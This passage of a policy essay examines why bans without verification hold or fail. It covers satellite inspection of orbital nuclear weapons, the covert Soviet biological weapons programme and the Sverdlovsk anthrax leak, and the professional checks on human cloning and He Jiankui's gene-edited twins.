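| What produces the neutrons | Natural protons | Photon beam | Photon beam |
| Area of the detector | 0.09 m² | 1 m² | 10 m² |
| Greatest useful distance | 4 km, as calculated for one week | 1.76 km | 0.71 or 2.91 km, depending on the beam |
| Time near each target | 7.2 days | About 6 minutes | Under a second |
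| How the target could defeat it | Shielding, or moving away | Moving away | Ordinary collision avoidance |

Checking every Starlink satellite would take 69 inspecting satellites of the kind that follow their targets, or 20 of mixed types. Either fleet would need five years and would have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single warhead. That may be too slow for timely detection, since the fleet of 69 would not reach half of its targets until day 673. Inspecting a random tenth would be much cheaper. If an inspection finds a warhead with probability κ, and inspectors check a share f of the satellites, the chance of exposing a state that has hidden D warheads is approximately

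1 − (1 − κf)^D

With κ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the chance of detection is about 9 per cent for one warhead, 37 per cent for five and 90 per cent for 25. Random checks would therefore work better against the large orbital force that officials worried about in 1966 than against a lone anti-satellite weapon.

Neither design is ready to fly. Huber's needs a powerful laser that nobody has yet qualified for space, and Danagoulian lists several engineering problems that he has not solved. Satellites can now approach one another far more easily than in the 1960s, but Porteous is too optimistic in writing that the technical obstacles of that decade no longer exist.

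Politics would limit both methods. A Russian satellite flew within four kilometres of a commercial Intelsat craft in 2022 without a serious crisis, but staying beside a military satellite for a week would be more provocative. Huber assumes that the parties would agree on quotas, advance notice and safe approach rules, and that a target would hold its orbit while an inspector came near. Somebody would also have to examine the inspecting satellites on the ground to assure everyone they were harmless.

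The old objection to inspecting payloads before launch, that it would reveal secrets about reconnaissance satellites, has weakened. Huber counts 121 orbital launch attempts in the year before the treaty opened for signature, and 48 of them carried reconnaissance satellites. Only about 5 per cent of launches carry them now, and governments no longer hide that they have them. Inspectors could examine most payloads without going near a reconnaissance satellite.

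Officials and outside experts met in Geneva on 26 and 27 May 2026 to discuss what could be done without reopening the treaty, and the Council on Strategic Risks and two other institutes published a report on the discussion. Secure World Foundation's *New Report Examines How to Verify the Outer Space Treaty’s Ban* (2026) describes the report as covering legal, technical and policy routes to verification. Governments would avoid a risky renegotiation by leaving the treaty's text alone. But Huber's inspections would still need a new agreement, and Russia, which vetoed a resolution that merely restated the ban, seems unlikely to sign one soon.

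### What kept warheads out of orbit

Fear of detection is most plausible as a deterrent against a large orbital force. Stationing dozens of bombs in orbit would have taken a long series of launches, which the other superpower would have noticed in time to respond. But both superpowers may also have held back because orbital weapons offered them little. Missiles on the ground and in submarines were more accurate, easier to protect, and accessible for maintenance. Soviet military records might show which reason mattered more, if they include a proposal for a true orbital force and the reasons for rejecting it.

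Detection can have played little part in keeping single warheads out of orbit, because the Americans did not believe they could detect one. They relied on a single warhead being useless. The treaty itself may have had some effect, since orbital weapons had supporters. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs wanted a loophole for nuclear-armed missile defences in orbit. When the *New York Times* reported in June 1967 that the Pentagon had plans for such a system, the State Department advised internally that it would violate the treaty. Nobody has shown that the government would have built the system without the treaty, so this is only modest evidence that the treaty made a difference.

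We cannot be sure that no state has ever put a nuclear warhead in orbit. If a single hidden warhead had only a 10 per cent chance of ever becoming public, someone who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that one existed would still think it 47 per cent likely after decades without a disclosure. A better reason to doubt that any state has done this is that, for most of the period, a lone warhead would have brought its owner great risk and almost no advantage.

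If Sputnik-S exists as described, it would test the ban at a time when there is more to gain from breaking it than before. If Russia launched it, radars would record a new satellite and its orbit, but Moscow could call the satellite a radar or a scientific experiment, as it did with Kosmos 2553. To disprove this, governments that knew otherwise would have to reveal how they knew or send their own satellite to look.

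## When a state wanted the forbidden weapon: the Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme any country has had. It violated the convention for about twenty years, and for the first seventeen Western governments had no detailed account from anyone inside the programme. This is the strongest evidence that an unverified ban fails when a state has a large incentive to break it.

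Both superpowers had advanced biological weapons programmes by the late 1960s, as Tucker and Mahan recount in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009), so the convention was not an anticipatory ban. The Soviet programme dated from 1928 and had its own institutes, an island test site and generals who believed in it. A ban on something nobody has built does not face that kind of opposition. The convention is still the best comparison for the Outer Space Treaty and ENMOD, because the same two superpowers settled all three texts within about ten years, and none of the three provides for inspections in the places where a breach would most likely happen.

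### Why Washington did without verification

The convention forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill bombs. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

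President Nixon gave up the American programme on 25 November 1969, before there was a treaty. A six-month review had concluded that germ weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Britain had proposed a treaty that summer that would ban research and include a verification procedure. The Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time and did not agree to a separate treaty on biological weapons until March 1971. The superpowers then removed both British provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to slides from a book talk by the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg (University of Maryland, 2013).

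In *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Iklé told a congressional committee that germ weapons were especially repugnant and that a widely accepted ban would discourage a secret arms race in biology. He added that the treaty's "limited verifiability" should set no precedent for agreements without these special conditions. His caution was sensible, but the American case still depended on the Soviet Union valuing the weapons as little as the Pentagon did. Officials had used their own gain to estimate the Soviet gain in the earlier inequality.

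### What the Soviet Union wanted

The Soviet programme was in poor shape when the Americans stopped theirs. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the programme had made no significant advances in the late 1960s and that some commanders thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Soviet genetics had also barely recovered from the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, which Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed on biology.

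Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov revived the programme. Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for molecular biology and knew that the party paid for weapons more readily than for medicine. Colleagues credit him, perhaps wrongly, with saying "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Smirnov had run the military programme since the 1950s and wanted to keep it. According to Zilinskas's reconstruction, they argued that genetic engineering could produce germs that resisted antibiotics or were deadlier than natural ones, and that the Pentagon was bound to try it. In 1971 a top-secret decree ordered the work to begin.

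The purpose of the weapons is less clear. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet planners might have spread plague or smallpox among Americans who had survived a nuclear war. Many of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed named China as the target, but none of them had the clearance to see a war plan. According to Leitenberg's slides, the defence ministry was unenthusiastic about the new programme and never had a working long-range missile to carry the germs. He thinks the programme may have been a weapons project that ran out of control. If so, one military directorate and some ambitious scientists had a much stronger incentive to defect than the Soviet state as a whole.

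KGB officers also told staff in briefings that the Americans were cheating, without showing any evidence. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had encouraged such suspicions. From the mid-1960s until 1971 it used double agents to mislead Soviet intelligence about its germ weapons, and after Nixon's announcement it spread the story that a secret programme continued.

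Leitenberg and Zilinskas suspected that this deception had led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The evidence for this is thin. In slides from a year later, Leitenberg reported that the available Politburo papers do not mention the deception and that no former insider had heard of it. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme was over. Laboratory staff may have sincerely believed that it was continuing, while officials above them merely found that belief convenient.

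### Biopreparat and its cover

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973 as a civilian drug and vaccine company. It had about forty research and production sites, a dozen of them large, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) profile *Biopreparat*. The defence ministry kept its own institutes, and the agriculture ministry worked on diseases of livestock and crops. FAS's *Biological Weapons* estimates that the whole programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at its peak. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, gives a figure of 65,000, but that covers all 65 years of the programme.

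The sites had post office box numbers for addresses and several layers of explanation, which Leitenberg's University of Maryland slides set out:

- The public heard that an institute did civilian work, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian.
- Staff with some clearance heard that the secret part was defence against foreign germ weapons.
- A small group officially knew that the work was for attack. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had this clearance.

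Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that only an infant could have failed to guess the truth. Many Biopreparat scientists later said nobody had told them about the convention. *Pravda* reported that the convention had come into force but did not print the first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Former programme workers later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB took the hospital records.

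News of the accident got out six months later, in October 1979, when a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report. American analysts then looked again at satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring, as Wampler and Blanton recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001). They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defence minister. These national technical means had recorded the emergency, but the analysts seem to have recognised it only after émigrés told them what to look for.

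Even then the images could not show what the laboratory was making. An American intelligence committee concluded in March 1980 that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site, according to the State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The State Department dissented: it accepted the evidence that weapons stocks had played a part in the accident, but saw too little evidence to conclude that the site was still producing them.

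The story about tainted meat lasted for more than a decade, partly because it was plausible. Anthrax was common among the region's livestock, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on germ weapons, examined the evidence for the CIA and doubted the accusation. There was considerable confidence in the treaty at the time. *Biological Weapons Disarmament*, a paper in Meselson's archive written after the convention took effect, credits the treaty and the American renunciation with having "essentially ended apprehension" that armies might come to accept germ warfare. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet doctors to present their account in the United States, and he called it "completely plausible".

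He changed his mind after he was able to visit Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from a compensation list of 68 names, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families. They identified 77 patients, 11 of whom had survived. They knew where 66 of the patients lived and worked, and plotted where each had probably been during the day that week. For 60 of them, this was within a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

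The date could be inferred from five victims who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it. The classes began on 2 April, and the first patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April.

The team also estimated how much anthrax had escaped. About 2 per cent of the workers in a ceramics workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind had died. If 8,000 inhaled spores kill half the people exposed to them, and people differ widely in susceptibility, the dose that kills 2 per cent is

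8,000 / 10^(2.05/0.7) ≈ 9 spores

On a normal curve, 2 per cent lies 2.05 standard deviations below the midpoint, and experiments on monkeys suggested that a tenfold change in dose moves the result by 0.7 of a standard deviation. In the team's wind model, a worker there would have inhaled a little over two of every billion spores released. Together, these figures imply a release of about four billion spores, weighing a few milligrams. Other assumptions about susceptibility gave a figure 150 times as large, or nearly a gram. American weapons experts ridiculed these estimates and argued that the release must have amounted to pounds.

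The quantity matters because the convention allows defensive research. A gram could have escaped from work on a vaccine, which officials at Compound 19 said they had been doing. A release of several pounds would point to weapons production. Meselson and colleagues had access to the city, the families and the autopsy evidence, and they established where the anthrax came from, but this was not enough to show that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

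### Two defectors and a president

The proof came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989 and spent months answering questions from British and American intelligence. The two governments wanted to settle the matter without publicity, so they protested privately in May 1990. Biopreparat helped write the Soviet denial. When its deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, took the denial to the foreign ministry, deputy minister Viktor Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

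Alibekov defected in 1992, took the name Ken Alibek and revealed that the programme was larger than American officials had alleged. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, now president of Russia, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, told President Bush that the American accusations were true. He admitted the deception publicly in May. He also recalled that, after the outbreak, the head of the KGB had asked for the production plant in Sverdlovsk to be scrapped, but the military had moved the work elsewhere. The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which took over production, could have made an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

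Tens of thousands of people had worked in the programme before its first major defector, Pasechnik, left. When he did, the programme was close to stockpiling genetically altered germs. According to Leitenberg, these were tested and ready by 1990, but none had yet gone into the stockpile.

### Would inspectors have made a difference?

Despite the Soviet breach, most of the more than 180 states that have joined the convention seem to have observed it. The United States closed a working programme and destroyed its stocks. But the lack of other exposed programmes is weak evidence of compliance, because if the largest programme in history could stay hidden for so long, a small one might never be discovered.

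Stigma had some effect even on the Soviet Union, which neither admitted having the weapons nor left the treaty. Zilinskas writes that the programme was classified more highly than nuclear weapons because the convention made it illegal. American researchers interviewed senior Soviet military planners in the early 1990s, and the two resulting volumes did not contain the word "biological". An army cannot make much use of a weapon most of its planners have never heard of, so the ban may have reduced the weapons' military value. But the secrecy also protected the programme from anyone in Moscow who might have stopped it.

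Inspectors could easily have missed much of the Soviet programme. Germ weapons and vaccines need much of the same equipment, which is why Vaynman and Volpe placed the convention in their "dead zone". Soviet hosts lied to the American and British experts who first toured the sites in 1991, and UN inspectors in Iraq took years to uncover a smaller programme there.

Yet even the prospect of visits influenced Soviet policy. By November 1986 the Politburo expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreigners into Soviet plants, and it began setting deadlines for destroying the germ stockpile and the machines that filled the bombs. The programme's managers repeatedly got the deadlines extended, and advanced research continued. This suggests that inspections would have made it risky to keep filled weapons but would have done much less to stop research.

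Investigators would also have been useful at Sverdlovsk. The autopsy slides that Meselson's team saw in 1992 showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. A foreign team with access to the same evidence in May 1979 could have disproved the story about meat within weeks, though the KGB would have tried hard to keep it from them.

### The failed protocol and the talks in Geneva

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open sites to one another. The visits confirmed Western suspicions, but they were reciprocal, and Russia demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. It also insisted on settling long lists of definitions before anyone visited its own military institutes. The visits ended in 1994, and the Bangor Daily News reported in 2012 that Russia still barred outsiders from three of those institutes.

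Meanwhile the convention's members were working on inspections that would apply to all of them. Government experts examined 21 methods in 1992 and 1993, from reading scientific publications to taking samples inside factories, and concluded that some would help. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. A 210-page draft of March 2001 would have created an organisation to visit declared sites regularly and investigate suspicious ones. The negotiations collapsed after the Bush administration rejected both the draft and the approach behind it that July, arguing that the protocol would not improve compliance and would harm American security and business.

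Leitenberg blames the United States for destroying the chance of verification. The American objection was fair when applied to routine visits, since a cheating state was unlikely to declare its weapons sites. It was weaker when applied to investigations, which could have followed up an incident like the one at Sverdlovsk.

The parties returned to verification only in 2022, when their review conference set up a working group. According to a statement quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), no issue would be "off the table", including legally binding measures. By August 2026 delegates had agreed, or nearly agreed, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the passages on verification that they were settling only list what later discussions might cover, so the parties were less close to inspection than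 that figure suggests. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December the whole process "risks imploding".

The last session under the group's mandate opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish, and the next review conference is due in 2027. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the convention had helped to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years but still offered no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). It is hard to prove that the convention helped to prevent a catastrophe, because for about a third of that time one of the main parties had the weapons and still did not use them.

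### How germs differed from rain and lasers

| | Soviet germ weapons | Rainmaking | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived value | High among the people who ran the programme | Low by the time of the treaty | Moderate, with good substitutes |
| Ease of hiding a breach | Easy, because the work resembles vaccine research | Easy for a few flights, hard for a long campaign | Hard, because a breach leaves blinded victims |
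| Belief that rivals were cheating | Common among staff, whom the KGB encouraged in it | Some American suspicion of Soviet research | Little sign of it |

Some breaches are easier to hide than others, partly because the treaties forbid different things. The Biological Weapons Convention bans possession, while ENMOD and the laser protocol let states develop and store what they may not use. Under a rule like the one for lasers, the Soviet Union could have legally kept its whole arsenal. Comparing the bans only by whether states broke them therefore makes the convention look worse than it should, because it prohibits more.

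Comparison with the United States helps show which of these features mattered most. It belonged to the same convention and was also free from foreign inspection, although Congress and the press would have made a secret programme harder to hide than in Moscow. From 1980, most of its intelligence agencies also believed that the Soviet Union was cheating. Yet there is no good evidence that the United States went back to making germ weapons. Its own review had found that they had little military use, whereas Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had persuaded the Soviet leadership that they would be worth having.

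## Do scientists stop or expose breaches? Human cloning and edited embryos

Skilled staff do not always expose a breach. Tens of thousands of people worked on Soviet germ weapons, and almost all of them kept quiet. But they worked in closed institutes for a state that could punish them, whereas biologists who study human embryos mostly work in the open and depend on journals, grants and the good opinion of colleagues abroad. The UN declaration on cloning is not binding, so if nobody has cloned a child, scientists may deserve the credit.

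A profession can affect every term in the earlier inequality except the gain. Colleagues who disapprove of an experiment raise S, the constant burden of doing shameful work. They are also more likely than outsiders to notice the experiment, which raises p, and they can end a career, which raises L.

### What colleagues and institutions can refuse

Anyone who wants to make a cloned or edited child needs money, human eggs, a laboratory and a doctor who will place the embryo in a woman. Most scientists also want recognition. Several groups can refuse one or more of these:

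- Journals can decline to publish. Medical journals generally want evidence of ethics approval and an entry in a public trial registry. Their refusal denies a scientist credit, but it comes after the experiment.
- Funders can turn down a proposal or cut off a grant. The US National Institutes of Health doesn't typically support embryo research, according to NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025), so it has few grants in this field to withdraw.
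- Ethics boards read a plan before work begins and can stop it, though they depend on what the scientist tells them.
- Licensing authorities can keep an experiment out of the clinic. Britain requires a licence for any work on human embryos. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve tests of new medical technology on people, and federal law forbids it to accept applications that involve edited embryos, according to a Bloomberg story that Jewish World Review reposted. Privately funded editing in the laboratory remains legal.
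- Scientific societies write guidelines that tell the others what to refuse.
- Police and courts can punish people who get past everyone else, if the country has a suitable law.

Congress attaches the American rule to the annual budget and has renewed it since 2015, but the rule would lapse if legislators left it out.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes the best-known guidelines. The 2016 edition prohibited research on heritable editing, which means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos to start a pregnancy, so that descendants may inherit the change. *Heritable human genome editing is 'currently not permitted'* describes how the society split its forbidden category in 2021 into research "currently not permitted" and research that is "prohibited", and moved heritable editing into the first group. Cloning a child remained prohibited.

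A letter to *Nature*, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American watchdog group that opposes heritable editing, complained that the society had defined the two groups inconsistently. One passage gave only safety as the reason for the "not permitted" group, while another also mentioned ethics. If safety is the main objection, the rule will weaken as the technique improves. The 2021 wording on editing still stands, because ISSCR (2025) revised only the rules on embryo models, which are embryo-like structures grown from stem cells.

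### Why nobody has produced a cloned child

To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell, prompt the egg to divide, and transfer the resulting embryo to a surrogate mother. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. She was the only lamb born from 277 such eggs.

Claims of human cloning soon followed. In April 2002 the press reported that Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, had a patient who was eight weeks pregnant with a clone. That December Clonaid, a company founded by a sect that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. A journalist arranged for independent experts to compare her DNA with her mother's, but Clonaid never gave them access. In January 2004 Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist based in Kentucky, said he had transferred a cloned embryo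 to a woman, and a few weeks later he said she was not pregnant. None of the three presented a cloned child for outsiders to test.

Scientists easily dismissed these claims because a simple DNA comparison would have proved any true one. But they had little power to stop the people making the claims, who worked outside universities and did not need research grants. If any of the three seriously tried to clone a child, they probably failed for biological reasons.

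South Korean researchers exposed a fraud that had passed peer review. In 2004 and 2005, Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University reported in two *Science* papers that he had cloned human embryos and grown stem cells from them. He was not trying to make a child. A former member of his team tipped off a television programme, and anonymous researchers then found duplicated photographs in the 2005 paper. In January 2006 a university panel concluded that Hwang had fabricated the results, and *Science* retracted both papers. A court later gave him a suspended sentence for embezzlement and for breaking the law on buying human eggs.

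The Hwang case is good evidence that scientists can expose a false claim of success. Rivals wanted to repeat the work, and anyone who showed it was false gained standing among them. Even so, the informant lost his hospital job, and angry viewers drove advertisers away from the programme. Colleagues have less to gain by reporting an experiment that is real but forbidden, and whoever runs it might publish nothing for them to check.

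In 2018 a team in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, two macaques named Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. The researchers said they had no intention of cloning people. Their results suggest how difficult it would be:

| Source of the nucleus | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Pregnancies | Live births | Surviving young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal cells | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
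| Adult cells | 181 | 42 | 22 | 2 | 0 |

Anyone who wanted to copy an adult would need the method in the second row, which produced no surviving young. With no survivors from 42 surrogates, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 7 per cent per surrogate. If it were 5 per cent in humans, a clinic would need 14 women for a roughly even chance of at least one surviving baby (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51 per cent). If each woman had a 10 per cent chance of telling someone outside, the chance that at least one told would be 77 per cent. A high failure rate therefore makes the work more likely to be exposed, as well as less attractive.

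Few people would want to clone a human, since infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and a clone of a dead child would be a different person. But customers have paid about $100,000 to clone a dog, and a company that Hwang set up after his disgrace made some of the clones. Scientists have evidently been willing to sell cloning where it is legal, works reasonably well and has buyers.

Professional restraint probably helped prevent human cloning too. In 2013 a team in Oregon cloned human embryos and grew stem cells from them, so a few laboratories can carry out the first stage of cloning a person. None is known to have transferred such an embryo to a woman. But the low success rates in monkeys would have given even a scientist with no scruples good reason to hold back. The method may improve. In 2024 the Shanghai institute reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than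 two years, after transferring only 11 embryos to seven surrogates.

### How He Jiankui got past every check

Editing an embryo is much easier than cloning one. A clinic creates the embryo by ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF), injects molecules that alter a gene, and transfers the embryo as usual. The chance of a birth is closer to that of normal IVF, so a secret trial needs only a few women.

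The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui ran such a trial at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. Cohen (2019) reconstructed it from interviews, emails and video in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*. In early 2017, He Jiankui told a small meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later, on 7 March, he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethics approval for the trial.

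The application had seven signatures from the hospital's ethics committee. The committee's chairman had once been a director of He Jiankui's company, Direct Genomics. After the scandal broke, the hospital said that the committee had never met about the trial and that someone had probably forged the signatures. The ethics review failed whether He deceived the committee or recruited it.

An AIDS charity helped him find couples in which the man had HIV. IVF with washed sperm would already protect the children from their fathers' virus. The trial also offered a change to a gene called CCR5 that might protect them from infection later in life. The first two couples met him in June 2017 and agreed to take part, and six more followed. In April 2018 he told several confidants that a woman was pregnant. She gave birth to twin girls that October.

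He Jiankui planned to go public after an international conference on genome editing in Hong Kong, ideally with a scientific paper. But he had described the project in China's official registry of clinical trials, probably because journals expect trials to be registered. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, found the entry, and the magazine published the story on 26 November 2018, the day before the conference. He Jiankui then released his account of the births.

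Two days later he presented his data, which showed that one of the twins had the change in only one of her two copies of the gene, so it would not protect her from HIV. He also revealed that a second woman was pregnant. The registry and the reporter had made the news public only a month or two earlier than it would have been, too late to prevent the twins' birth or the second pregnancy. The earlier exposure may still have stopped further embryo transfers.

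### The people who knew

Ryan Ferrell, whom He Jiankui hired to handle publicity, counted about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening, according to Cohen. Some encouraged it and others objected, but none is known to have alerted a regulator or made the plan public before the twins were born.

Stephen Quake of Stanford, He Jiankui's former supervisor, advised him against the experiment and later urged him to get proper ethics approval. When Quake heard about the pregnancy, he wrote back, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, spent more than half an hour in early 2018 telling He Jiankui why the plan was wrong, and assumed he had talked him out of it. Porteus later said he wishes he had alerted other experts, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, kept meeting He Jiankui in the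 hope of slowing him down, without realising that the trial had begun.

Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised Direct Genomics, learned of the pregnancy by email. Mello replied that the experiment put the child's health at risk and that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". Emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that he still remained an adviser to the company (Choi and Marchione, 2019, *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*).

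The role of Michael Deem, He Jiankui's doctoral supervisor at Rice University, is still disputed. Deem told the Associated Press that he had been in China when potential participants gave their consent, but his lawyers later denied that he had met the parents. According to Williams in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, a source told the news site STAT that Deem regularly received data from the trial, which he also denies. Rice investigated him, and he has left the university.

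*Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that some of those who knew defended their silence by saying they had been unsure what He Jiankui intended. That defence is believable from Porteus and Hurlbut, but not from people who had been told about the pregnancy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that Francis Collins, then head of the US National Institutes of Health, said scientists had an ethical but not a legal responsibility to speak up.

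It was also unclear whom to tell. An American scientist could have written to a Chinese ministry, a university or a newspaper, but none of these had a recognised duty to investigate a confidential warning from abroad. Reporting a mere suspicion might have ruined an innocent colleague. After the scandal, a World Health Organization committee recommended a confidential way to report such work.

If each of the 60 had independently had a 5 per cent chance of raising the alarm, there would have been about a 95 per cent chance that at least one would do so. Either a typical confidant must have been less likely than that to speak up, or their decisions were not independent. He Jiankui chose whom to tell, and people in a group may each expect somebody else to act. A large number of witnesses is therefore much less protection than it appears.

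People also disagree about whether scientific leaders had set clear enough limits. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict conditions. He Jiankui cited its report in his ethics application and told the Hong Kong organisers that he had met all the criteria. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, argues that the scientific leadership helped bring about the experiment by failing to draw a bright line. Two members of the committee reject this, and one, Alta Charo, doubts that a flat prohibition would have stopped He Jiankui.

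A flat prohibition would have helped the people around He Jiankui, even if Charo is right about him. Quake could tell He to follow the proper ethical process because that process could conceivably have ended in approval. If every guideline had prohibited the work outright, people would have had reason to report him when they saw an ethics form, instead of being reassured by it.

### Punishment afterwards

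After the experiment came to light, He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and he lost the leadership of his company. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Prosecutors had to use a general medical offence because China had no specific crime of editing a baby. Since 2021, implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been a crime in China, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

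His papers on the trial were still unpublished in early 2019, when the Center for Genetics and Society's *Recent Human Germline Editing News* reported that *Nature* might still be considering the main one. But the prospect of a famous paper had already helped motivate him to run the trial.

The punishment may have discouraged others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to edit embryos for couples who carried a gene for deafness. The Russian health ministry said it was too early, and he is not known to have started a pregnancy. But he had asked for permission in public, so officials could refuse. The case is better evidence for licensing than for the idea that colleagues will expose a secret trial.

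No other edited births have come to light since the three Chinese children. This is weaker evidence that bans are being kept than the absence of known clones would be, because an edited child looks like any other and nobody would think to test its DNA. People learned about the twins partly because the scientist who edited the embryos wanted to be famous. A clinic that wanted only its fees would have less reason to announce such a birth.

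### Companies that want edited babies

He Jiankui was already interested in the business. In August 2017 he asked a consultant to find investors for "genetic medical tourism", with Thailand as a possible base, Cohen reports. In 2018 he discussed opening a clinic in China with a fertility doctor from New York. Since 2025, American companies have pursued embryo editing openly:

| Company | Known backing | Place of work | Stated aim |
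|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | $30 million | San Francisco; has explored other countries, possibly the United Arab Emirates | Prevent inherited disease, after safety research |
| Manhattan Genomics, followed by Origin Genomics | Not disclosed | New York | Correct genes that cause severe disease; research only for now |
| Bootstrap Bio | Not disclosed | California; planned human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027 | Go beyond preventing disease |

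Preventive's investors include Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, husband of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2025). In KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, Katherine Long of the *Wall Street Journal* said that executives had privately claimed to have found a couple willing to take part. The founder, Lucas Harrington, called this inaccurate and said there would be no baby until research had shown the method to be safe.

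Cathy Tie, who was briefly married to He Jiankui, co-founded Manhattan Genomics, first called Manhattan Project. She says he has no role in her work. In March 2026 she announced that the company had ended and that she was starting Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under an independent ethics board. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes the company testing its technology on cells in New York. Bloomberg reported Bootstrap Bio's Honduran plan in 2025, based on investor documents. None of these companies is known to have started a pregnancy.

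A company can choose the country whose rules suit it. Long said that editing embryos is legal in the Emirates, while Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) says that no country has a law explicitly permitting heritable editing. Both can be right if Emirati law neither forbids nor explicitly permits it. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025, after scientists, lawyers and patient groups objected. A national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision on whether to allow the practice.

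The gene therapy industry has the strongest commercial reason to oppose these companies, because a damaged child could turn the public against treatments for existing patients. He Jiankui warned in 2017 that one failure "may kill the entire field". In May 2025 the industry's trade body and two scientific societies called for a ten-year worldwide halt to heritable editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) describes the practice as too risky and ethically fraught for clinical use. One of the societies, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, again opposed heritable editing that November, calling it "ethically indefensible" (ISCT, 2025). Neither statement can bind a company that belongs to none of these bodies.

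Laboratory progress is making it harder to object to embryo editing on safety grounds. On 1 June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University reported using base editing on human embryos that were not meant for pregnancy. Base editing changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, which avoids some of the damage older methods cause. The team altered two genes, one affecting cholesterol and the other a form of haemoglobin. Zimmer (2026) described the accuracy as unprecedented. According to IOCB Prague, a partner institute, the researchers also grew stem cells from six-day-old edited embryos, which gave them enough material for detailed analysis.

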